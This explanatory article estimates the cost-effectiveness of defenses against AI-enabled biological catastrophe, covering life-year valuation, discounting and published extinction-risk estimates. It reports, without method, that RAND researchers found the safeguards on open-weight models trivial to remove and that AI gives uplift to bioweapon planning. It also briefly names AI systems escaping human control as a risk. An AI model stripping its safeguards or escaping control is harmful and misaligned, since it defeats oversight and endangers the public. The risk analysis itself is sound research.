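# Cost-effectiveness of measures against AI-enabled biological catastrophe

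## What goes into a cost-effectiveness estimate for preventing a biological catastrophe?

A biological catastrophe is a natural, accidental or deliberate disease outbreak that kills on a far larger scale than ordinary epidemics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at about 100 million deaths. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American nonprofit, uses a threshold of ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by confirmed count. No deliberate attack has come near either threshold. The deadliest in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's review, a Japanese attack in China, set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The concern is that AI may give more people the ability to cause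 deadlier outbreaks.

A cost-effectiveness estimate measures how much it costs to make a biological catastrophe less likely or less deadly. Academics, think tanks, the World Bank and the staff of philanthropic foundations produce them. A health ministry may want one before committing to a surveillance program, a regulator before imposing a rule on an industry, and a foundation when choosing between two grant proposals. Much spending goes ahead without one. The US federal government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much that money had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

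### The terms and the formula

The calculation starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1 percent chance of an outbreak that kills a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, even though neither outcome would kill 10,000 people.

Someone who dies at 5 loses more years of life than someone who dies at 85, so health economists prefer to count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) rather than deaths. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that health planners in rich countries typically regard anything under $100,000 per QALY as a reasonable purchase.

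Other studies convert deaths directly into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The benefit-cost ratio is the monetary value of the benefits divided by the costs, and a measure with a ratio above 1 is worth more than it costs.

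A cost-effectiveness estimate also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits. The rate matters because a government pays for protection now and may not need it until decades later. At 1 percent a year, a benefit 30 years away keeps about 74 percent of its value, but at 5 percent it keeps only 23 percent. Few people object to discounting money, because it can earn interest in the meantime. Whether to discount lives is a moral question, which is especially important when the lives are those of future generations.

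Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the pieces together in one line:

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the measure. N is the expected number of events over the period the spending covers, which is a century in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate. L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes. N × L is the expected loss, and N × L × R is the part of that loss the measure avoids. For disasters short of extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 50 life-years per death, which would be too many for a disease that mainly kills old people.

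### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. A government can run a protective program for ten years at $200 million a year, so C is $2 billion. Its advisers put the chance of a catastrophic outbreak at 1 percent a year, so N is 0.1 for the decade. The outbreak would kill a million people with an average of 20 healthy years left, so L is 20 million life-years. The advisers think the program would remove 5 percent of the risk. Without the program, the expected loss is 2 million life-years. The program would save 5 percent of that, or 100,000 life-years, at $20,000 each.

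The program is cost-effective at a threshold of $100,000 per life-year. It would remain so as long as the chance of an outbreak stayed above 0.2 percent a year, the break-even probability at which its expected benefit equals its cost.

The benefit-cost ratio depends on how the analyst values a life. At $100,000 per life-year, the program's benefits come to $10 billion and the ratio is 5. If the analyst instead uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million, roughly what US agencies use, avoiding 5,000 expected deaths is worth $50 billion and the ratio is 25. So a reader cannot compare ratios from two studies without checking which method each used.

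The $20,000 is also an average, but a government deciding whether to expand a program needs the marginal cost, meaning the cost of the next life-year. Suppose the first $1 billion buys four of the five percentage points of risk reduction and the second buys only one. Life-years from the first billion then cost $12,500 each, and those from the second cost $50,000. Both still count as cost-effective here, but a program with an excellent average could be a poor use of additional money.

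### Where AI enters

That example doesn't include AI, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation has no separate term for it. Their more conservative models extrapolate from the past, and they acknowledge that such models miss the main source of future risk, which is technology that puts advanced weapons within more people's reach. An analyst can account for AI through N, L or R. On RAND's podcast, Guerra sorts the dangers of AI in biology into uplift, novelty and circumvention, which correspond fairly well to the three terms.

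Uplift, the increase that AI gives to someone's chance of carrying out a biological attack, raises N. Some experimental evidence for uplift comes from controlled trials cited in the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), in which people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when a leading AI model helped them. But in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway, after which the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

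Motive may be scarcer than capability. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. That record suggests a low base rate, but it is much weaker evidence about how the rate would change if the number of capable people grew by a large factor.

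N should also include accidents if the measure works against them. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biological work, some of them in poorly equipped laboratories, and that accidents may increase as a result.

Novelty mainly affects L. A pathogen new to human immune systems can spread and kill more easily. People can now use AI models to produce entirely new viruses, although those mentioned on RAND's podcast infect only bacteria.

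AI can lower R by helping attackers circumvent defenses that used to work. Some sellers of synthetic DNA check orders against lists of regulated sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will miss organisms that AI has designed from scratch, though it says designing them is still considerably beyond the most advanced systems. AI can also raise R, because the models that worry biosecurity researchers are speeding up drug discovery. Axios's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reported Anthropic's announcement that its Claude model had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an early step in making a drug.

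In the invented example, if uplift doubles N, the cost per life-year falls from $20,000 to $10,000. If attackers learn to evade the program and R halves, the cost rises to $40,000 instead. Whether a rise in AI risk makes a defense more cost-effective therefore depends on whether AI also weakens that defense.

### The measures on offer

Defenses can act at any point between an attacker's first intention and the last patient.

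| Family | Examples | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting knowledge | Safeguards that make AI models refuse dangerous requests; managed access, which opens sensitive tools and data only to vetted users | Number of events (N) |
| Restricting materials | Synthesis screening: checks by sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA on what customers order and who they are | Number of events (N) |
| Detecting | Monitoring of AI use for signs of misuse; metagenomic surveillance, which means sequencing all genetic material in a sample so that unknown pathogens show up too | N before a release, L after it |
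| Blocking transmission | Elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters; far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs and that researchers are studying for occupied rooms | Loss per event (L) |
| Treating | Vaccines, drugs and the factories to make them quickly | Loss per event (L) |

The measures in the last two rows work whatever the origin of the outbreak, so an analyst can count their benefits against natural pandemics as well as attacks. A chatbot's refusal does nothing to stop a virus that jumps from an animal to a person, so its N has to be smaller. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly separates causes, with one pathway for a malicious actor and another for an accident in legitimate research.

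RAND published a map made specifically for AI-enabled attacks in August 2026: *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, by Guerra and colleagues. The team assessed what different kinds of attackers could manage at each step from first idea to finished weapon, and looked for measures that would add friction at the steps nobody can skip, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. They arrived at nine, which RAND (2026) describes in four groups:

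- Three limit who can get hold of hazardous knowledge and AI tools, for example by building protections into open-source models and by opening sensitive systems only to approved users.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for biological precursors.
- Two look for misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and through sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
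- Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response to an outbreak.

RAND's summary lists nine measures but gives no cost or risk reduction for any of them. The list does not include masks or germicidal light; Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) cover physical preparedness separately in another RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. RAND funded the research partly with unrestricted gifts, one of them recommended by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. RAND states in *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that donors have no influence over findings.

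The most useful point in the RAND work for filling in the formula is that different attackers call for different defenses. Guerra says model safeguards might stop a lone individual but will not by themselves slow a sophisticated state program, which only the prospect of failure or exposure might deter. R therefore depends on how much of the expected loss each type of attacker accounts for, as well as on the measure itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard stops half of all lone attackers and no one else. An analyst who attributes 80 percent of the expected loss to lone attackers would put R at 40 percent, while one who attributes 20 percent to them would put it at 10 percent. Their estimates of the safeguard's value would differ fourfold even though they agree on how well it works.

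Deterrence makes the table slightly less clear-cut. An attacker may not bother to start an outbreak that a country can contain fast, so a measure that seems to lower only L may also lower N. This effect is hard to quantify because nobody can count deterred attacks.

The cost, C, can also be hard to estimate. RAND warns that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, so the full cost may include years of diplomacy. Axios notes that restricting open biological data risks slowing legitimate science. C should include that loss even though it appears in no agency's budget.

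### Why R is always partly a judgment

Researchers can't test a program to prevent catastrophe the way they test a drug, by giving it to one group of patients, withholding it from another and comparing the results. The invented program cuts a yearly risk of 1 percent to 0.95 percent. To detect a difference that small with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need roughly 600,000 years of observation with the program and as many without it, as well as attackers who did not adapt.

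Researchers can test individual parts of the problem. A laboratory can measure how many particles a mask filter stops, and a team can place suspicious DNA orders and see which sellers fill them. Guerra's group tested open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". In the same interview, she describes such tests as snapshots and says that the risk from end to end is really hard to test. To estimate R from these snapshots, researchers need a model of how an attack or an outbreak unfolds, a survey of experts, or an analogy with something better understood.

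Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a World Bank estimate that bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. By analogy, they applied the 20 percent to bioterrorism and biological warfare. For events that could end humanity they cut it to 1 percent, reasoning that whoever designed such a pathogen would design it to defeat medicine. The 1 percent figure seems sensible but is a guess, and their finding that preventing extinction is the cheapest way for biosecurity to save life-years depends partly on it. If the true figure were 0.1 percent, each life-year saved that way would cost ten times as much.

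R is even harder to estimate when measures are combined. Two layers that each stop half of all attacks stop 75 percent together if they fail independently, so the second layer adds only 25 percentage points. It adds less if the same skilled attacker can get past both. It can also add more. Someone who queries several AI models and orders from several DNA suppliers may look harmless to each company, and Guerra and colleagues argue that the pattern becomes visible only when the companies pool their information. An estimate that evaluates each measure separately will miss both kinds of effect.

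Because so many inputs are uncertain, several of the later studies use a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each input a range instead of a single value, and a computer draws one value at random from every range, thousands of times. The results show how widely the estimate could vary and how often the measure would not be cost-effective, though they still depend on the ranges the analyst chose. A few draws in which R is almost zero produce absurdly high costs per life-year, which distort an average of the individual results, so it is sounder to divide the average cost by the average number of life-years saved.

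## What does a life-year cost if the risk is human extinction?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. Counting those future lives makes L in the formula enormous, so even a tiny probability of extinction becomes a large expected loss. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) applied this reasoning to asteroid impacts. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last about as long as *Homo erectus*, its closest relative. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he found that a deflection system could save life-years for about $2.50 each.

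Ten years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the method to disease. Following Matheny, they assumed a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, and they rounded the loss from extinction to 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) life-years.

### Three guesses at the probability

Nobody can estimate the frequency of human extinction from past cases, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three other approaches.

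The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance that a natural one would. Nobody had checked whether the participants were good at such forecasts, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do.

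The second approach starts from the risk of accidents in laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in American research would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. They also assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million per year.

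The third approach extrapolates from smaller attacks and wars. Their death tolls roughly follow a power law, so the frequency falls by the same factor each time the toll grows tenfold. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, that factor is about 3. If the pattern continues, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of such disasters would lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million. This is a very long extrapolation from attacks that mostly killed a handful of people or nobody, and the pattern may break down well below 5 billion deaths.

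### From probability to price

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that bringing health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century would cost about $250 billion. They assume that maintenance would cost less than the initial work but that the whole system would need occasional upgrades.

The best case in the power-law model illustrates the formula. An extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year is 0.00014 expected extinctions per century. Multiplying by 10^16 life-years gives an expected loss of 1.4 trillion life-years. The program prevents 1 percent of that loss, or 14 billion life-years, so at $250 billion it costs about $18 per life-year saved.

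| Model | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, no discounting | At a 1% discount rate | At a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

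In the survey row, the $5 comes from the participants' figure for natural pandemics and the $0.125 from their figure for engineered ones, so the two ends of the range are for different dangers.

Without discounting, all of these costs are far below those for smaller attacks. If the program works against an attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people once a century, a life-year costs $250,000 to $2.5 million. For incidents that kill ten people or fewer, the cost is at least $25 million.

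This comparison depends almost entirely on L, the size of the future, and barely on the assumed 1 percent cut in extinction risk. Even the highest undiscounted cost per life-year for extinction, $1,600, is less than 1/150 of the lowest cost for smaller attacks, so the order would reverse only if the true reduction in risk were less than 1/150 of the assumed one.

The comparison doesn't depend on the $250 billion either, since a cheaper program would lower every cost per life-year by the same proportion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the three-person unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, cost less than $1 million a year. Running that unit for a century would cost about 1/2,500 as much as the health program, so it would be equally cost-effective if it removed 0.0004 percent of the risk. Nobody knows whether it removes more or less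 than that.

### What discounting does to the result

Most policymakers answer to people alive today and in the near future, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with a discount rate on both costs and benefits. Ten billion people living forever, discounted at 5 percent a year, add up to about 200 billion life-years. At 1 percent, the total is about 1 trillion, still one ten-thousandth of 10^16. Discounting also reduces the cost, because much of the $250 billion is due decades from now, so the two rates give fairly similar results.

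Only the survey model then stays under the $100,000 benchmark for health care. The power-law model comes close, at $110,000 in its best case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary health care is more cost-effective under their two conservative models. They add that preventing extinction is still more cost-effective than preventing small attacks, but this doesn't hold for all their estimates. The worst discounted figures for pathogen research are several times higher than $2.5 million, the top of the range for attacks that kill tens of thousands. Discounting costs and benefits together would leave that range roughly unchanged.

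They also say that prevention is cost-effective, even for people who care only about the near term, if the risk of extinction is above 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) a year. This doesn't fit their own results. At that level of risk, their discounted figures imply a cost of only about $1,500 to $2,600 per life-year, and the cost doesn't reach $100,000 until the risk falls to around 2 in a million a year. Perhaps they meant 0.0001 percent, or 1 in a million, which would be much closer. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would rule out the natural-pandemic end of the survey model, which is comfortably cost-effective in their table.

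A reader who distrusts the survey may still have to give it some weight. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when an estimated probability is extremely low, doubt about the estimate tends to raise the risk, since the models behind it could be wrong. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in the power-law figure of 0.014 percent per century and gives the survey's 2 percent a 1 percent chance of being right. The weighted average is 0.034 percent, more than double the power-law figure, and at a 5 percent discount rate the cost falls from $190,000 to about $77,000 per life-year. Because so little trust in a very weak survey can change whether the spending looks cost-effective, there is reason to do more research before spending large sums, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend.

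### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such estimates are inflated by many orders of magnitude. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full but disputes the calculations.

He first objects to confusing cumulative risk, the risk over humanity's whole future, with the risk in a single period. His main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed 10^16 future lives over a billion years and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That figure is correct only if the reduction is in cumulative risk. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. Many researchers on the subject put this century's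 risk at 15 to 20 percent, and people alive now have little power over the risk in distant centuries.

The second objection is that biology is only one possible cause of extinction. People saved by a biosecurity program may still die out later from nuclear war or another cause, which shortens the future that the program protects. Suppose that all causes together give humanity a constant 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year. Its expected future is then about 1,000 years (1 divided by 0.001). Ten billion people for 1,000 years make 10^13 life-years, a thousandth of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure, so their cost of $18 per life-year becomes $18,000. An expected future near 1.6 million years requires a total risk below about one in a million a year. At exactly one in a million, humanity could expect only about 800,000 of those 1.6 million years.

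Thorstad recalculated the costs with a constant background risk and a 1 percent cut in biological risk that lasts for one century, which is all that the $250 billion was meant to buy. His figures for the survey model need a correction, because he copied its lower probability as 0.5 percent instead of 0.05 percent. With the original probability, his formula gives these costs per life-year:

| Model | Total extinction risk of 1% per century | Total extinction risk of 20% per century |
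|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Pathogen research | $3,100 to $156,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws | $1,800 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

(Biological risk can't exceed the total, so the survey's 2 percent counts as 1 percent in the middle column.)

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health programs. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that such programs save a life for several thousand dollars, which he converts to about $100 per life-year. Almost nothing in the table is that cheap. But a rich country's health ministry that pays up to $100,000 per life-year would fund everything in the table except part of the pathogen-research row. His objection is therefore a serious problem for a philanthropist who could buy bed nets instead, but a much smaller one for a government.

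The program's cost per life-year depends only on biology's share of total extinction risk. If b is the biological risk per century and r is the total risk, the program adds 10^12 × 0.01 × b/r life-years, where 10^12 is a century of life for 10 billion people. Dividing $250 billion by that gives a cost per life-year of $25 divided by b/r. If biology accounts for a tenth of the total risk, a life-year costs $250 whether the total is 1 percent or 20 percent. Biology would have to account for at least a quarter of the total to meet the $100 benchmark, but only 1 part in 4,000 to meet the $100,000 benchmark.

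In this version of the formula, if AI makes biological attacks easier and changes nothing else, biology's share of total extinction risk grows and a life-year becomes cheaper to save. If AI also creates extinction risks of its own, total risk may grow faster than biological risk, and saving a life-year through biosecurity would then cost more.

Economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan got a similar result from a different starting point. In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), published in the journal *Risks*, they estimated the benefit of halving all non-natural extinction risk from 2026 to 2125, after which the risk returns to its old level. This includes risks from AI and engineered viruses, but they don't estimate those separately. They assumed a constant population of about 8.4 billion, a horizon of 1.6 million years and no discounting.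 They derived a plausible range for the total risk, about 0.07 to 1.5 percent a year, from experts' published guesses.

The top of that range is twenty times the bottom, but the gain varies only from 35 to 49 years of expected human survival, or 296 billion to 412 billion life-years. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but protects a shorter future, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The article's monetary values are less reliable because it gives the benefit as $1,315 trillion to $1,831 trillion in one passage and $3,582 trillion to $4,988 trillion in another.

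The economists didn't estimate what halving the risk would cost. If biological threats make up a tenth of the risk and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's program removes 1 percent of that tenth, scaling down the economists' result gives a gain of 0.6 billion to 0.8 billion life-years, at roughly $300 to $420 each.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the population may not stay at 10 billion even without a catastrophe. He cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 billion to 30 billion more people are ever born. Thirty billion people living 70 years each would have about 2 trillion life-years, roughly a five-thousandth of 10^16. Using that figure would raise the power-law model's cost to between $90,000 and $250,000 per life-year. Some people expect groups with large families to reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that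 fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably share their parents' views on family size. Projecting today's fertility over many centuries and holding the population constant for 1.6 million years are both speculative.

### If the danger passes

Defenders of the large estimates dispute the assumption that background risk is constant. They argue that risk may be high now and very low later, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention several developments that could make extinction from disease far less likely, including better vaccines, better surveillance and eventually the settlement of space.

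The reply makes a large difference to the cost per life-year. Suppose the total risk stays at 20 percent per century for three centuries after this one and then nearly vanishes. Humanity has about a 51 percent chance of surviving those three centuries (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so life-years cost about twice as much as in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's undiscounted results. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the chance drops to about 1 percent and life-years cost almost ninety times as much as in those results.

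An analyst also does not have to be confident that the danger will pass, because even a 1 percent chance of a safe future of 10^16 life-years is worth 10^14 life-years in expectation, 25 times as much as a future with a constant extinction risk of 20 percent per century.

But for humanity to be likely to survive most of the 1.6 million years, the risk would have to drop from 20 percent per century to less than about 0.01 percent, a factor of 2,000. It would have to drop fairly soon and then stay that low for longer than our species has existed. Someone who thinks today's risk is higher must believe in an even larger fall. Thorstad adds that this would be politically difficult, because each generation suffers only a small part of the harm from extinction and can't make later generations keep the risk low.

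Very large futures also make the calculation hard to use. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's paper, cites an estimate of 10^52 future people. With that figure, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of success saves 10^40 lives in expectation, and any program that lowers extinction risk at all is more cost-effective than any hospital. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* disputes this inference, arguing that a safer present may barely raise the probability of such vast futures. An analyst choosing between two measures against the same extinction risk doesn't have to settle this, because L is the same for both and cancels out.

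### Whether future people count at all

Everything so far treats the absence of future people as a loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Alexandrie and Eden explain in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that if only the present generation matters, the deaths of the first 99 percent are the larger loss. Parfit held that if all generations matter equally, the deaths of the last 1 percent are the larger loss, because they prevent everyone who would have come later from existing. Beckstead, Singer and Wage also consider this lost future the worst aspect of extinction.

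Opponents say that creating a person can't benefit that person, however good the life would be, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Unlike discounting, which still gives a little weight to a life in the year 3000, this view gives no weight to possible people, though it may give full weight to people who are going to exist anyway.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* roughly estimates what is still at stake on that view. At the time, 7.6 billion people were alive and had an average of 32.5 years left, so sudden extinction would have meant losing 247 billion life-years, about 40,000 times less than 10^16. With this figure as L and no discounting, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's program costs about $5,000 per life-year at the survey's 2 percent risk, but more than $700,000 in the power-law model.

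On this view, catastrophes that leave survivors become relatively more important, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost table omits those between attacks that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction. We can estimate the missing costs from their power law for terrorism, which implies a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills at least 100 million people. If the health program removes 20 percent of that risk, as they assume for smaller attacks, preventing such deaths costs at most $25,000 per life-year, without counting future generations. If it removes only 1 percent, as they assume for extinction, the cost could be as high as $500,000.

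## Is prevention worth paying for if only people now alive count?

Governments routinely decide how much to spend on safety without relying on the value of distant generations. When the US Department of Transportation considers a new rule for cars, it multiplies the number of deaths the rule should prevent by the value of a statistical life and compares the result with the cost. A government can use the same method to decide how much to spend on reducing the chance of a biological catastrophe.

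### What a small cut in risk is worth

Economists measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) in two ways. Some ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. Others observe what people pay for smoke alarms and airbags, or how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) reports that the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) cites a study of American soldiers' re-enlistment decisions that implies only $3 million to $4 million.

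Suppose an outbreak would kill all 335 million Americans, and a program lowers the chance of it by 1 in 10,000. The program would avoid 33,500 expected deaths. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, that is worth $335 billion, or $1,000 to each person. If the outbreak would kill only 1 percent of the population, the same cut in its probability would be worth $3.35 billion.

If the program takes ten years to start protecting people, discounting reduces the $335 billion to about $250 billion at 3 percent a year and about $170 billion at 7 percent.

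This calculation requires only the size of the cut in risk, not an estimate of how likely the outbreak was originally. But nobody can say whether a cut of 1 in 10,000 is plausible without some idea of the original risk.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. Shulman was an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, fifty times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold.

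Their package would run for ten years in the United States and covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its costs come from several places:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's 2023 plan for biological threats, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that sequences genetic material in wastewater and waterways | $122.4 billion |
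| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this avoids 181,500 expected deaths.

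The value of those lives depends on the other inputs. Shulman and Thornley give a deliberately cautious calculation and one that they consider more realistic:

| | Cautious | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
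| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 | 20 |

Some of the Americans the package would save in 2035 were not yet born in 2025, when the decade begins. Shulman and Thornley estimate that people already alive in 2025 would receive 80 percent of the life-years saved. Counting only those people reduces the cautious estimate of the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The package does less well if the government values life-years instead of lives. At $100,000 per QALY and the 7 percent discount rate, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at $412 billion. Subtracting the fifth that goes to people not yet born leaves about $330 billion. That is less than the $400 billion they allow for costs, but slightly more than the $319.6 billion sum of their cost estimates.

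Their evidence for the 0.1-point reduction is thin. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what the number means but gives little reason to believe it. They also argue that the reduction is modest. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the total risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85 percent per decade, so the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of that risk.

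### Does every part of the package pass?

Readers of an online draft objected that the ratio of 1.6 is only an average. Some of the measures, or the last few billion dollars spent on each, would probably fail a cost-benefit test, so a government should fund a smaller package.

The cost table suggests this is a serious problem for biosecurity in particular. Biological measures make up about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion, but in Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are only 3 percentage points of risk over the next century, against 10 for AI and 5 for nuclear war. If each part of the package removed risk in proportion to these numbers, biology would provide a sixth of the benefit, or about $108 billion in the cautious calculation. That is less than the biological measures cost, so they would fail the test, while the other two parts would pass easily. In the more realistic calculation,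 the biological measures would pass, with a benefit of about $1.3 trillion.

This split is crude because Ord's 3 percent covers only pandemics that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, not those that kill 5 billion people but allow a recovery. Biosecurity spending would also prevent smaller pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argue that the biological measures' effect on outbreaks the size of COVID-19 would be enough to justify them. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

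They treat AI as a separate danger, mainly the risk that AI systems escape human control, and don't estimate how much AI adds to the biological risk. If AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, reducing biological risk should account for more than a sixth of the benefit.

Critics of the draft also pointed out that official appraisals usually discourage speculative inputs, especially when they decide whether a program costing hundreds of billions of dollars goes ahead. Thornley agreed that better estimates should be a high priority and that a fuller analysis would have to compare costs and benefits at the margin. But he replied that the main calculation was cautious at almost every step: it rounds the cost up, assumes the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end, and ignores smaller catastrophes. He thought it plausible that each measure would pass a cost-benefit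 test on its own under more reasonable assumptions. He added that a speculative but unbiased estimate is just as likely to be too low as too high.

The reply answers part of the objection. The cost, the discount rate and the value of a statistical life (VSL) are cautious by the standards of US agencies, and anyone can check them. But the ratio rises from 1.6 to 20 mostly because the higher estimate assumes a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. That assumption is a judgment, and nobody can test whether it is biased because the event has never happened.

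At the cautious valuation, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. At the higher VSL and lower discount rate, it breaks even at about 1 in 4,000. If the true reduction is 1 in 10,000, the package as a whole is not worth its cost under either set of assumptions, though its cheapest parts might be.

### What forecasters' numbers imply

Ord's estimates are high compared with those of professional and serious amateur forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 people spent four months estimating the risk of various disasters. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The organizers kept biology out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, but asked about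 it in a survey afterwards.

Forecasters in the tournament put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8 percent, with 0.8 points from engineered pathogens and 1 point from natural ones. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They put the chance that disease would cause extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, at 0.012 percent.

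An informal calculation uses Shulman and Thornley's method to put a monetary value on these forecasts. It gives 18.6 million expected deaths from biological catastrophe and 1.2 million from biological extinction. The first figure is based on each catastrophe killing exactly 10 percent of humanity, the minimum under the definition, so it is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. The two figures overlap slightly because the catastrophe category includes extinction.

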